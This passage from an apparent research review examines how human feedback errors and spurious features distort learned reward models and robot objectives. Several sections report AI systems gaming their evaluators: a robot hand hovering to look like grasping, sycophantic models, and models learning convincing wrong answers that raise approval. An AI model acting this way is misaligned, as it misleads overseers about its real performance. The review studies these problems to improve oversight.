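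The method also needs mistakes to compare. If every photograph of a water bird had water in it, the classifier could get them all right by relying on the water, and there would be no mistakes to show on the right side of the screen. This is why Singla and Feizi chose their features without using the network's errors.

### Explanations when nobody suspects anything

Engineers often have to judge a model that hasn't visibly failed. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) imagine an engineer who receives a network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays. The network relies on a hospital's tag in the image, but she has no reason to suspect this. They tested whether three common kinds of explanation could reveal such a problem. Heatmaps mark the pixels that influenced the model's answer, concept methods measure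 how much the answer depends on a concept the user names, and training-example methods list the training examples that most influenced it.

They built in the defect themselves so that they would know the right answer, adding a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a model as defective if adding the mark to images of other classes changed its answer to that class more than 85% of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time for every mark.

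Then they asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to assess classifiers of dog breeds. Some participants were in a group that knew about possible spurious signals, and the others had no warning. They rated how likely they were to recommend each model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). These are the median ratings:

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Defective model, no warning | Defective model, warning |
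|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept method | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both a warning and the concept method rejected the defective model. Without a warning, people who saw an explanation rated it 3 instead of 4, which is a real difference, but a 3 would not stop anyone from using the model. The warning also lowered the rating of the sound model from 4 to 3 among people with the concept method and among people with no explanation. People who had a warning but no explanation preferred the defective model to the sound one, which suggests that suspicion is of little use without a way to test it.

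The concept method can only confirm a suspicion, since the user has to name the concept first. In the researchers' automated tests, heatmaps often marked the tag even when the model didn't rely on it, and on images without a tag they gave little sign that anything was wrong. None of the heatmap methods dealt reliably with the blurred background.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reply that explanations do contain the information, but often in a form that people can't perceive. They trained 100 defective and 100 sound models for each kind of mark, then used a second network, in place of a person, to tell the two apart from their explanations. On simple drawings of shapes, it was right 71% to 89% of the time, depending on the mark and the kind of explanation, compared with 50% for guessing. But unlike the engineer with the knee X-rays, the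 network had first been trained on many explanations labelled as coming from defective or sound models, and it was tested on the same mark.

### Auditing language and reward models

Explanations of text classifiers often highlight words, and these words can be as puzzling as heatmaps. In a user study in *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025), participants saw the words a classifier used to recognize fake reviews. When they couldn't work out why a word mattered, they ignored it or made up an explanation that had no basis in how the classifier behaved. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers did something similar when they explained their choice of stockings.

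A language model then suggested broader patterns that might underlie the words, and eight participants began to think about patterns instead of single words. They examined the suggestions carefully but tended to accept those that agreed with their own rules of thumb. Someone who does this could easily reject a correct explanation that involves a spurious feature, because such features are often surprising.

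In recent work on reward models, people instead judge which answer they prefer. For *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), the researchers chose the suspicious features themselves, including jargon. They had a language model rewrite answers to contain more jargon at roughly the same length, then asked people which version they preferred. They did this for 100 pairs per feature and measured how often reward models disagreed with the majority. The participants didn't have to notice the jargon or know that anyone was studying it.

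*RewardExplainer* (2026) also automates the search. A program examines 50 pairs of answers for each reward model and proposes reasons why the model scored one answer higher. It keeps a reason as a possible bias only if people preferred the other answer and editing the answers confirms that the reason affects the score. The method thus relies on people to judge whether the model should use a feature, and on edits to test whether it does. But because of the first condition, the program misses any bias that people share with the model. If people also prefer an answer just because it is longer, they will agree with the reward model, and the program will discard length as an explanation.

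A program can also list the features that a model might wrongly rely on. In *UNMASK* (2026), a language model reads training texts without their labels and proposes superficial patterns that a classifier might use. It writes each pattern as a rule that is either true or false of any text, so that a program can check it.

In the *WeAudit* study (2025), 45 students spent three weeks searching for biased or harmful images produced by text-to-image models. They first saw examples of expert audits, and the researchers recruited 84 crowd workers to verify the students' reports. But noticing a biased or harmful image is different from finding out why the model produced it. There still seems to be little direct evidence on how well ordinary users can find the features that current language and reward models rely on.

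### What helps

Contrasting examples are the best-supported way to help people spot these features, but someone has to set them up. If the arm's owner had spent another week watching it avoid a laptop on the same blue mat, she still couldn't have told whether it was avoiding the laptop or the mat. She needed to see it work with the two in separate places.

A short list of candidate features saves people from having to imagine them, but the five people in the pilot study had a list and still did no better than chance. A list is mainly useful for choosing which features to vary in an experiment.

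A feature gets onto the list because someone already suspects it. That suspicion often comes from experience with other models, which a robot's owner may not have. A technician who had seen another arm follow a mat would think of moving the laptop off its mat, and could find out within a minute whether this arm also followed the mat. The owner could run that test just as well if the technician told her what to look for.

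## What do human error and inconsistency do to a representation learned from feedback?

If nobody moves the laptop off its mat, its owner will keep correcting the arm based on a wrong guess, and the arm will keep learning from her corrections. Most learning methods allow for some mistakes in feedback, but they usually assume that the mistakes are unrelated to any feature of the situation. When mistakes depend on a feature, the machine learns them too, and more feedback only makes it learn them more precisely.

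### A model of people who slip

The formula that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe, in which the probability of a choice grows with exp(β × its value), is called the noisy-choice or Boltzmann model, after the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann. When there are only two routes, A and B, it becomes

ln [P(A) / P(B)] = β (U_A − U_B)

The left side is the log-odds of choosing A. It is zero when she picks each route half the time and grows as she picks A more often. On the right, U is again how much she wants each route, and β is how reliably she chooses. Under this model, she often picks the worse route when the two are almost equally good, and rarely when one is much better. Developers of language models use the same equation to turn comparisons of answers into a reward model.

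Suppose she would choose the detour over the direct route 90% of the time, which gives log-odds of ln 9, or 2.20. She answers on a faulty touchscreen that flips 20% of her answers at random. The robot then records a choice of the detour in

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

of the comparisons. The log-odds fall to 1.05, less than half their true value, but the detour still comes out ahead. The order survives any rate of random flips below 50%.

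More comparisons won't recover the 2.20, because the recorded share settles at 74% however many she makes. Random error therefore averages out enough for the robot to learn which route she prefers, but the robot still underestimates how strongly she prefers it. This can matter when it weighs several preferences against each other.

Suppose she rejects routes over the keyboard 99% of the time and chooses the slightly quieter of two routes 60% of the time. The true log-odds are 4.60 and 0.41, so it would take twelve advantages as small as the slight reduction in noise to outweigh the danger to the keyboard. After the same random flips, the rates in the robot's data are 79.4% and 56%, which give log-odds of 1.35 and 0.24. If the robot learns the strength of each preference separately and then adds them up, six small advantages are enough for it to carry the mug over the keyboard.

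Feedback can also look random when it isn't. β and the difference in value appear in the equation only as a product, so a single comparison can't distinguish a weak preference from a careless person. A person may also seem careless because the robot lacks the feature she is responding to. In their work on teaching features, Bobu and colleagues estimate β by comparing a person's push with the gentlest push that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount. If she pushed much harder than that, the estimate of β is low, which they take as a sign that she probably cares about something the robot doesn't know about.

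### When errors follow a feature

Now suppose that people rate a language model's answers, and that the developer wants them to reward accuracy. In fact they score each answer by

rating = accuracy + 0.5 × length

where length 0 stands for the shortest answers in the data. A wrong answer with accuracy 0 and length 3 gets 1.5, while a correct answer with accuracy 1 and length 0 gets 1. With β at 1, raters who compare the two choose the wrong answer about 62% of the time.

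A reward model trained on a hundred such comparisons might give length a weight near 0.5. With unlimited data, the weight would be exactly 0.5, and the model would confidently rank the long wrong answer above the short correct one. It would also predict new ratings from the same people as well as any model could.

Length is spurious for the developer's task, but it predicts the feedback, and making an answer longer causes its rating to rise. Length would therefore count as non-spurious under Wang and Jordan's definition, as long as the labels came from these raters.

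The raters may have had a decent reason to favor longer answers. If longer answers in the data were more often correct, a rater without time to check the facts would do better by choosing them. But in this example, more than two units of padding raise an answer's score more than correctness does, so a language model trained to get high scores can add length without adding accuracy. The correlation between length and correctness then breaks down.

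Rater errors can also cause a reward model to ignore a feature. If raters never notice a certain kind of factual mistake, their ratings don't depend on it, so training doesn't teach the reward model to take it into account. A reward model pretrained on a lot of text may still represent the mistake internally, but its scores won't reflect it.

### The same behaviour, opposite wants

A better learner might try to subtract the 0.5 × length. It would need evidence beyond the ratings that the raters are making a mistake, because people who like long answers would give the same ratings.

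Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is general. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour. The planner contains all her skill and all her biases. A pair explains her behaviour π if

p(R) = π

They then assume the robot knows exactly what she would do in every situation, so a lack of data can't be the problem. Even so, for any reward function there is some planner that produces her behaviour. Suppose she always steers the mug around the laptop. She might want nothing and move her arm out of habit, she might want exactly the movements she makes and choose them perfectly, or she might want to avoid those movements and reliably do the opposite of what she wants.

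Scientists usually deal with absurd explanations like these by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Any explanation of her behavior has to contain enough information to reproduce it, and the three absurd explanations need almost nothing else. A realistic account of her wants and biases takes a longer program. Reversing that account, so that she wants the opposite and plans in the opposite way, adds little length. A preference for simplicity would therefore favor the absurd explanations and would hardly distinguish the realistic one from its reverse.

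Being cautious doesn't protect the robot either. Whatever it does, its shortfall will be at least half the largest possible for any robot under some reward function that fits everything it has seen.

The argument about simplicity depends on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the realistic account is very short. People often agree when they judge each other's mistakes, which suggests that they share assumptions about what people want and how they go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. They don't claim that wants are unknowable, but they argue that a robot needs some of these assumptions too, because it can't learn them from behaviour alone.

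It helps to ask the raters whether they would still prefer the long answer if they knew it was wrong. But their reply is also behaviour that needs interpreting. To treat it as evidence, we have to assume that people usually mean what they say and that their considered answer matters more than their first one. Both assumptions are reasonable for most people.

### How wrong can the model of a person be?

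No assumption about how people err will be exactly right. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various kinds of irrationality and compared a learner that knew which kind it faced with one that always assumed the noisy-choice model. The wrong assumption impaired learning far more than the irrationality itself did.

One simulated person could see at most four steps ahead. She walked to a poor reward nearby because she couldn't see a much better one further away. A learner that assumed her errors were random inferred that the poor reward was worth nearly as much as the good one. But when the learner had an accurate model of how a person was irrational, it could sometimes learn more from that person than from a perfectly rational one.

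Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how much a slightly wrong model of a person distorts the inferred objective. They proved that when people choose from a continuous range of actions, the squared error in the inferred objective can be more than half of the largest possible, even when the robot's model of the person is arbitrarily close to the truth.

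Suppose a robot tries to infer how much a woman cares about her laptop from where she puts her mug. If she didn't care about the laptop, she would find one tiny spot, 41.37 centimeters away from it, extremely attractive. The spot is so small that this hardly affects her behaviour overall, and a model that leaves out the quirk is almost perfect. But if she puts her mug on that spot, that is strong evidence that she doesn't care about the laptop, and a robot using that model may conclude that she does.

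Hong and colleagues point out that this requires someone to place the quirk exactly where the data are, which is unlikely to happen by accident. They rule out such cases with a condition on how choices respond to wants. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never lead them to choose vanilla. Under this condition they prove that, on average over possible sets of data,

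squared error in the inferred objective ≤ (2/c) × error in the model of the person

The model's error is a standard measure of how far its predictions are from what the person does, averaged over the situations she encounters. The constant c is larger when her behaviour depends more sharply on what she wants. If c is 4 and the model's error is 0.02, the squared error in the inferred number is at most 0.01, so the number is typically off by no more than 0.1.

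Hong and colleagues conclude that better models of people will steadily improve what machines learn from them. Their formula shows only that the upper limit on the error falls, and the error itself could still rise at times while staying under it. The limit can also be very loose. For short-sighted people, the limit on the model's error depends on the discount factor, which is the share of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay. With five possible moves, rewards of up to 1, and discount factors of 0.9 in the model and 0.8 in the person, the formula allows an error of 50. A model could have an error that large if it gave a probability of about one in 10²² to something the person always does.

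Their experiments are more reassuring than the formula. In small grid worlds, simulated people underestimated how often they would slip off course or cared too little about later rewards. In a game about landing a spacecraft, ten real people tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate these ten people and treated it as the true person, then gave the learner a series of increasingly accurate models of it. As the models improved, the error in the inferred objective shrank, and no small error in a model caused a large error in the objective.

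In these experiments, however, the learner had to find only one number, such as the value of the goal or the position of the landing pad. It already knew everything else about the objective, so the results don't show what happens when the representation lacks a feature. Hong and colleagues also assume that the data determine a single correct objective, which sets aside the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raised. Their result is reassuring for anyone whose model of a person is nearly correct, but it doesn't help them check whether the model is nearly correct.

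### What the rater believed

People sometimes give wrong feedback because they misjudge what the machine did. In 2017, researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, and people rated videos of its attempts. The hand sometimes stopped between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp, so people approved.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose to interpret such feedback by modelling what the evaluator believes. They assume that she likes each feature to some degree and adds these up:

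true value = Σ (how much of the feature is present) × (how much she likes it)

feedback = Σ (how much she believes is present) × (how much she likes it)

Suppose the two features are "grasps the ball" and "hovers in front of it", and the evaluator gives a hovering hand a score of 1 because she believes it has grasped the ball. A robot that doesn't model her belief attributes the score to hovering and learns to hover. If it has an accurate model of what she believed, it can attribute the score to grasping and learn to grasp, even though she has never seen a successful attempt.

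This approach separates what she wants from what she thinks happened. If she approves of a coffee delivery because she believes the laptop stayed dry, unaware that coffee was leaking through a crack in the mug, the robot can still learn that she values a dry laptop. It can then use its own sensors to determine whether a cracked mug keeps the laptop dry.

A robot may be unable to learn everything a human evaluator wants from her feedback, even if it knows all her beliefs. If the camera angle always makes hovering look like grasping, she never believes the hand is hovering, so her feedback can't show what she thinks of hovering. Lang and Forré prove that this ambiguity disappears when her beliefs about everything she might see are varied enough, in a precise mathematical sense, to cover the combinations of features that can actually occur.

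Their theory is not yet a working method, because the robot would need to know which features she thinks in, how much of each is really present, and how much she believes is present. Lang and Forré acknowledge that nobody has a full list of the features a person thinks in. A wrong guess about her beliefs could also do harm. If the robot assumed that she had noticed the seeping coffee and approved anyway, it would learn that she doesn't mind leaks.

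### Features taught with a mouse

All these theories take the list of features as given. When people also teach a robot the features, their errors can affect the representation directly. In the 2022 study of feature traces, as reported in the 2024 review by Bobu and colleagues, features taught one at a time lost most of their advantage over raw input when they were noisy.

The raw input in that study was 27 numbers giving the positions of the arm's joints and the objects around it. One method trained a network to learn the objective directly from these numbers and from demonstrations. The other learned each feature first and then how to combine them. When an expert taught the features on the real arm, the second method came closer to the true objective in most comparisons, but the network did about as well when the objective depended only on height above the table.

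Twelve people who were new to the method then taught three features: height above the table, distance from a laptop and distance from a person. Because of the pandemic, they did this online by dragging a simulated arm with a mouse. Each feature they taught was far better than an untrained one and not significantly worse than the expert's, but twelve people are too few to show that their features were as good as the expert's.

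Bobu and colleagues found that when the robot lacked only one feature, learning it from a beginner still gave a clearly better objective than the network did. The advantage was no longer reliable when the robot had to build the whole objective from features taught by beginners.

This difference may come partly from how errors add up. Suppose each taught feature has an error with a variance of 1, and the objective gives them all the same weight. One such feature adds a variance of 1 to the objective. Three add 3 if their errors are unrelated, but 9 if the errors are the same each time, for example because the person misjudges depth on a flat screen in the same way for every feature. (The numbers are invented, and the study didn't measure whether beginners' errors were related.)

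The comparison was also unfair to the beginners. The network learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real arm, while the beginners had only a simulator, and some complained that they knew what they wanted to show but couldn't do it with a mouse. Bobu and colleagues advise caution about the result for this reason. In the main text of their review, they call the error of noisy features comparable to that of raw input, but in the appendix they say only that the gap gets smaller. The safest conclusion is that a representation taught by people is worth having if they can teach it accurately, and that a robot can probably tolerate one poorly taught feature better than three.

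The people who taught all three features better than average were also more confident, before they saw any results, that the robot had learned correctly. The study had twelve people and many questions, so this could be a coincidence. If the pattern is real, a robot could ask its teachers how sure they are.

### Confident answers

People's ratings of language models show which features they respond to, even though they don't teach those features one at a time. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had one group of crowd workers score answers for overall quality and another mark ten kinds of error in the same answers. They calculated how much each kind of error lowered the score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors and misstatements of what was in the request lowered it much less.

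The study also included answers that a model had written to a different question. Raters scored these lower than the answer beside them more than 97% of the time, so nearly all the raters were paying attention. But they marked the misplaced answers as containing more factual errors and more self-contradictions, although neither depends on the question. Apparently they decided that an answer was bad and then found other faults in it.

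To test the effect of tone, Hosking and colleagues gave models hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or unsure of themselves. They checked 300 answers themselves for each kind of error and compared their findings with the crowd's. The crowd missed factual errors in general, and missed more when the answer sounded confident. Tone even reversed which answers seemed more accurate. The crowd reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer, probably because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims.

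The researchers also found fewer factual errors in answers written in complex language, but the crowd's reports showed no such difference. People therefore missed a useful clue, in addition to relying on a misleading one. The researchers acknowledge that their own checks aren't a perfect standard, because they knew what they were looking for.

Assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68. This could mean that confidence raises scores, or that good answers sound more confident. If confidence raises scores, a model trained on them should become more assertive than its quality justifies. Llama 2 did sound more assertive than the other models in the study at the same level of quality, and it is the only one that Hosking and colleagues describe as trained on a large amount of human preference data. But it also differed from the other models in other ways, and they call this evidence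 preliminary. The models are also very old now. Errors in current models' answers are probably harder to find, which might make raters rely even more on tone.

### Agreement and approval

If raters favor answers that agree with the user, training should make a language model sycophantic, meaning that it tells users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found that matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred in an existing set of comparisons. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that had made ChatGPT too flattering. It later said that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had probably contributed.

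Agreement isn't always a fault. Someone who asks whether her kitchen looks nice may mainly want encouragement, but if she asks whether her mug is safe to use, she needs the truth. A thumbs-up looks the same in both cases, so a reward model can easily learn to score agreement highly whatever the question.

Training can also increase the number of errors that people miss. According to Lang and Forré, Wen and colleagues showed in 2024 that language models trained on human feedback can mislead people who lack the time or skill to check the models' answers or code, so that these people overestimate how well the models perform.

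Approval can rise without any improvement in accuracy. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and raters approve all of those and 20% of the wrong ones, for an overall approval rate of 60%. During training, the model learns to write more convincing wrong answers, and raters now approve half of them. Overall approval rises to 75%, so a developer who looked only at approval would think the training had worked, even though the model is still right only half the time.

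A developer who measured the raters' error rate before training would also be misled, because the share of wrong answers they misjudged rose from 20% to 50% while the raters stayed the same. The noisy-choice model can't account for this rise because it assumes that the trained system can't increase people's errors.

### Skipping a song you like

People who know that a system learns from them may try to correct for their own weaknesses. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) considers a listener who wants calm music while she works but also loves a singer whose songs distract her. She decides deliberately whether to start listening to something, but impulsively how long to continue. The music service tries to maximize her listening time.

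Suppose she listens to six songs in a row when the service plays the singer and three when it plays calm music. The service then gets more listening by playing the singer, although this gives her less of what she came for. To change that, she has to refuse the singer more than half the time, which brings the singer's average below three songs. Each time she refuses, she gives up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later.

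Shirali proves that this is worthwhile only for users who look far enough ahead. The others end up with what suits the service. Users may need to look very far ahead, but a small, deliberate signal, such as an extra click to show disinterest, greatly reduces how far. The argument is mathematical, with no data from real listeners, and it assumes that users' deliberate side is fully rational and that the service can work out how its users behave.

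If she does start refusing, the noisy-choice model will fit her choices even less well, because she is now turning down songs she would enjoy. A service that treated each refusal as a sign of dislike would infer that she no longer liked the singer, and would also leave those songs out on Saturday night, when she would love to hear them.

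## How can a system learn from people without treating them as ground truth?

A music service that takes every refusal as dislike makes the same kind of mistake as the robot arm that took a push meant to correct its tilt as a preference about its height. Both interpret a person's behaviour using only the explanations they already have. Several methods are designed to avoid this mistake, but all of them still rely on people for something, so to judge a method we need to know what it assumes people get right.

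### Doubting the list of features

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a person who pushes a robot arm sideways because it passes too close to her. The robot has no feature for its distance from her, but her push also brings the arm nearer the table, so with the usual learning rule the robot infers that she wants the arm lower.

Their robot first checks whether that explanation makes sense. Someone who only wanted the arm lower would have pushed straight down, with less effort. The robot therefore compares her push, u, with the gentlest push that would have had the same effect on its known features, u*, as in the researchers' later work on teaching features. Its estimate of β is

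β̂ = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

where ‖u‖² measures effort and k is the number of joints in the arm. β̂ serves as the robot's confidence that something on its list explains the push. Suppose, in invented units, that she pushes an arm with seven joints with an effort of 10. If the gentlest equivalent takes 9, β̂ is 7/2, or 3.5. If a straight downward push would have taken only 3, β̂ is 7/14, or 0.5.

To find out what counts as a low value, the researchers collected pushes for which they knew whether the relevant feature was on the robot's list. From these examples, the robot estimates the probability p that a new push concerns a feature on its list, and changes its weights by roughly p times the usual amount. It therefore learns little from a push that probably concerns something else.

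Twelve people tested the estimate by correcting an arm's distance from the table, its distance from them, or the angle of the cup it held. The researchers then analysed the recorded pushes with different lists of features. β̂ was significantly higher when the list included the feature the person was correcting, and close to zero when it didn't. In a second study, twelve people corrected a cup that travelled too high or at the wrong angle. The cautious rule kept the arm significantly closer to the ideal path than the usual rule did when the robot lacked the feature being corrected, and the two rules did about equally well when the robot had it.

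Participants also reported less unwanted learning with the cautious robot, but they didn't rate it significantly better at completing the task, perhaps because a robot that ignores a push meant to correct the cup's angle keeps holding the cup at the wrong angle.

A low β̂ can also come from a careless person. Whether someone stumbles against the arm or deliberately pushes it away from her body, the push would be an inefficient way to change the arm's height. The robot should learn little about height in both cases, so it can avoid a wrong update to its weights without knowing which happened. But it needs to know before it decides what to do next, because it should ask only the person who pushed deliberately to teach it a feature.

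Repeated corrections would help the robot tell accidental pushes from a missing feature, since accidents are scattered while a missing feature keeps prompting pushes in the same situations. In their 2024 review, Bobu and colleagues describe collecting more data as burdensome and unsuitable for a robot that has to notice the problem while it is working. They add that the confusion often arises with inexperienced users, who will presumably be most of the people who own such a robot.

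The method does not filter out errors that people make efficiently. If the woman with the laptop wrongly believes that coffee spills less when the mug travels low, she will push the arm straight down, β̂ will be high, and the robot will learn her mistake at full strength.

### What she mentions and what she leaves out

A robot could avoid some of this guesswork by asking her what she cares about. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) asked people to compare pairs of mushrooms, say which features they preferred, and describe what had mattered. Their program also learns from what people leave out. If someone prefers one mushroom for its color and shape, the program infers that weight didn't matter, swaps the weights of the two mushrooms, and adds the new pair to its data with the same preference.

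This creates a lot of data with little human effort. If two mushrooms differ in six features and a person mentions one, the program can swap the other five in 31 combinations. Peng and colleagues assume only that the unmentioned features were irrelevant to this comparison, so the program swaps the values in the pair and doesn't add new ones.

In simulations, this approach needed fewer comparisons to learn an objective than using comparisons alone, especially when only one of the six features mattered. It also did better when a language model converted real people's descriptions of flights into lists of relevant features. The researchers then tested three ways of asking people about mushrooms, with twelve people in each group, and got a similar result. People who gave descriptions didn't report significantly more frustration than people who only compared mushrooms, but with groups this small,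 the study could easily have missed a difference.

Silence is good evidence that a person doesn't care about a feature, but it is poor evidence about a feature she has overlooked. Suppose she watches two deliveries. In one the mug is level and sound, and in the other it is tilted and has a hairline crack. She prefers the first delivery "because the mug is level". If a and b are the advantages of a level mug and a sound one, her answer means that

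a + b > 0

The program now swaps the crack and keeps her answer, which adds

a − b > 0

If both pairs count equally, the best fit sets b to zero. The robot would have attributed her original answer partly to the mug being uncracked. After the swap, it has learned that cracks don't matter, although she never considered them.

The experiment couldn't reveal this problem because participants had a complete list of what mattered. They received a scoring rule and learned to calculate how tasty each mushroom was. The results show that people can report a preference they have been given, but not how well they can report their own.

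### Letting a language model edit the features

People who correct a robot in words usually leave a lot unsaid. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses a language model to fill in the rest. When a user says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", the model first checks whether the robot's existing features cover the correction. If they don't, it names a new feature, such as distance from the laptop, and writes the code to compute it. It then infers a likely broader intention and extends the feature to other electronic devices. Finally, it removes features that no longer seem relevant, such as distance from a wooden bowl.

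Words determine only which features are on the list. The robot still learns the features' weights from demonstrations, so if the user says "stay even further away from the laptop", the program ignores the part about how much further.

The researchers compared this program with one that only adds features, one that only removes them, and one that has a language model rewrite the whole list at once. They scored each robot's route from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best possible). Across seven simple navigation problems, the full program's average score never fell below 0.91, while the others' averages fell as low as 0.59, 0.43 and 0.64. In longer tests with a simulated arm, the full program usually needed one or two corrections, while the others got worse as corrections accumulated.

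Twelve people then typed their own corrections and rated the full program higher than the two single-purpose ones at understanding what they meant. But they were correcting the robot towards preferences the researchers had chosen, such as keeping coffee away from electronics or a lit candle away from tissues. Almost anyone would share these, so a language model can easily guess them. The researchers acknowledge that this kind of common sense "breaks down for personal or counterintuitive" preferences.

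The woman whose laptop is broken has a preference of that kind. If she tells the robot to be careful with the things on her desk, a language model will probably list the laptop before her handwritten notes. A better model than the GPT-4o used in these tests might generate a clarifying question, but someone would still have to tell it that the laptop is going to be recycled. The model may also supply facts she doesn't know, for instance that cracked mugs leak. The program therefore replaces some of her judgment with common opinion, which is likely to help on causal questions and may do harm on questions of value.

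### Learning the features from comparisons

A person doesn't have to name any features if the robot can learn them from her choices. *What Matters to You?* and its extended version, *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, do this for robots that see through a camera. The robot starts with a vision network trained on ordinary photographs. The person ranks sets of three videos by how much she likes what happens in them, and training adjusts the network until videos she likes about equally are close together in its representation.

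Suppose i, j and k are three videos and d is the distance between two of them in the representation. The probability that she would count j as more similar to i than k is

e^(−d(i,j)) / (e^(−d(i,j)) + e^(−d(i,k)))

With distances of 1 and 3, this comes to 88%. Training adjusts the representation to make her actual rankings as probable as possible. To measure d, the program matches the frames of one video with those of the other so that the total difference between matched frames is as small as possible. The robot then earns reward when its own frames closely match those of a demonstration she likes.

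An ordinary reward model has to learn both which features matter and how to score them from the same rankings. This method uses the rankings only to learn which features matter. In a simulation where a robot arm had to push two objects together to a target, the method succeeded about 70% of the time with 150 rankings, roughly as often as a robot trained on the true reward. With 25 rankings, it still succeeded about 45% of the time. None of the alternatives succeeded much more than 10% of the time. An ordinary reward model trained on the same 150 rankings responded to the robot's own arm and the background, neither of which mattered for the task.

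The reward model was at a disadvantage because the new method also used ten expert demonstrations. But several of the other alternatives used the same demonstrations and the same way of matching frames, and differed only in their representation. Their failure is better evidence that the new method worked because of its representation. The researchers also tried the method on a real robot arm that had to pick up a bag of chips by its edges, lift a cup and put a fork in a bowl. They report that it needed 20 rankings from real people, a fifth of the usual human feedback.

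The simulations replaced the person with a program that ranked videos by the true reward. The program never overlooked anything, so these results can't show what happens when people overlook something. If a real user ranks deliveries by how smoothly the arm moves because she thinks jerky motion causes all spills, the representation will be organized around smoothness.

The length of the videos also matters. If each video stops when the mug reaches the table, a delivery in a cracked mug looks as good to her as any other, so her rankings don't train the network to distinguish the two. If the video runs for another five minutes, she sees coffee spreading towards the laptop and ranks that delivery last. The network might then learn to represent the crack, even if she never works out where the coffee came from. Longer videos would therefore let her contribute a causal feature just by judging results.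 However, training adjusted only the last layer of the network, so the robot still couldn't detect a crack too fine to affect the output of the earlier layers.

### Weighing the raters

Developers of language models often have several people's judgments on the same question, so they can compare the raters. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, complain that training usually treats a vote of three to two the same as a vote of five to nothing. They assume that each pair of answers has a "latent true preference", either one of the answers or a tie. For each rater, they estimate a table of probabilities, such as how often the rater votes for answer B when A is truly better.

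Nobody knows the true preferences, so the program guesses them from the votes, uses the guesses to estimate how reliable each rater is, and then uses those estimates to improve the guesses. It repeats these steps until the results barely change. It then drops every pair that looks like a tie and gives the remaining pairs more weight in training when reliable raters agree about them.

Huang and colleagues tried this with two small language models, two collections of ratings and three training methods. Scores on automatic tests of answer quality rose in 32 of 36 comparisons, though many gains were small. One model trained by a common method won 46.6% of its comparisons against an older GPT-4, up from 43.7%. Most of that gain came from the cleaned-up votes, and less from the weights.

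This is partly because the weights are quite mild. The formula is

weight = ½ (tanh(s/λ) + 1)

where s is 1 when reliable raters all agree and 0 when they are evenly split. The function tanh is 0 at s = 0, so even a perfectly split pair keeps a weight of 0.5. With λ at 1, a vote of three to two among equally reliable raters gets 0.51, compared with 0.88 for a unanimous one. Dropping ties has a much larger effect. In one collection, the share of pairs the program treated as ties rose from 12% under simple averaging to 29%, and in the other it rose from 12% to 32%.

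Those pairs could reflect careless ratings or real differences in what people want. The votes alone can't settle which, because the program measures a rater's reliability by agreement with an answer it inferred from everyone's votes. Suppose eight of ten raters prefer brief answers, while the other two consistently prefer every step spelled out. If all the votes count equally, s is 0.28. If the program gives each of the eight a reliability of 0.9 and each of the two a reliability of 0.1, s rises to 0.82, and the disagreement almost disappears from the data.

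The estimate of the true preference can penalize the two even more heavily. If someone votes against the inferred answer nine times out of ten, her vote for B counts as evidence for A. This is sensible if she has read the scale backwards, but strange if she just likes long explanations.

Huang and colleagues say the true preference is a statistical summary and isn't meant to force one correct answer on everybody. They also found that most people with extremely low scores had rated very few pairs, so those scores reflect a shortage of data more than bad judgment or unusual taste. But the benchmark scores can't show whether the method suppressed anyone's preferences, because each benchmark gives one overall result, which could rise even if the model became useless to two people in ten.

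To tell careless raters from those with a minority view, researchers could ask the low-scoring raters the same questions again, as in the consistency tests for annotators. Careless raters would often change their answers, while those with a minority view would mostly repeat them. Researchers could also have different groups of users judge the finished model and report each group's results separately.

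On factual matters, a minority of raters may be right. The crowd workers who missed errors in confident answers all made the same mistake, so a rater who checked the facts would have disagreed with them and received a low reliability score. Weighting raters by agreement therefore reinforces the errors they share, even though it removes those they make separately.

### Teaching her about the crack

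All these methods change how the robot interprets a person's feedback. In their review, Bobu and colleagues suggest that the robot could also change what she knows. Both could start with an incomplete list of features. They would take turns, with the robot learning her representation and then teaching her its own, until they shared one that was better for the task than either original.

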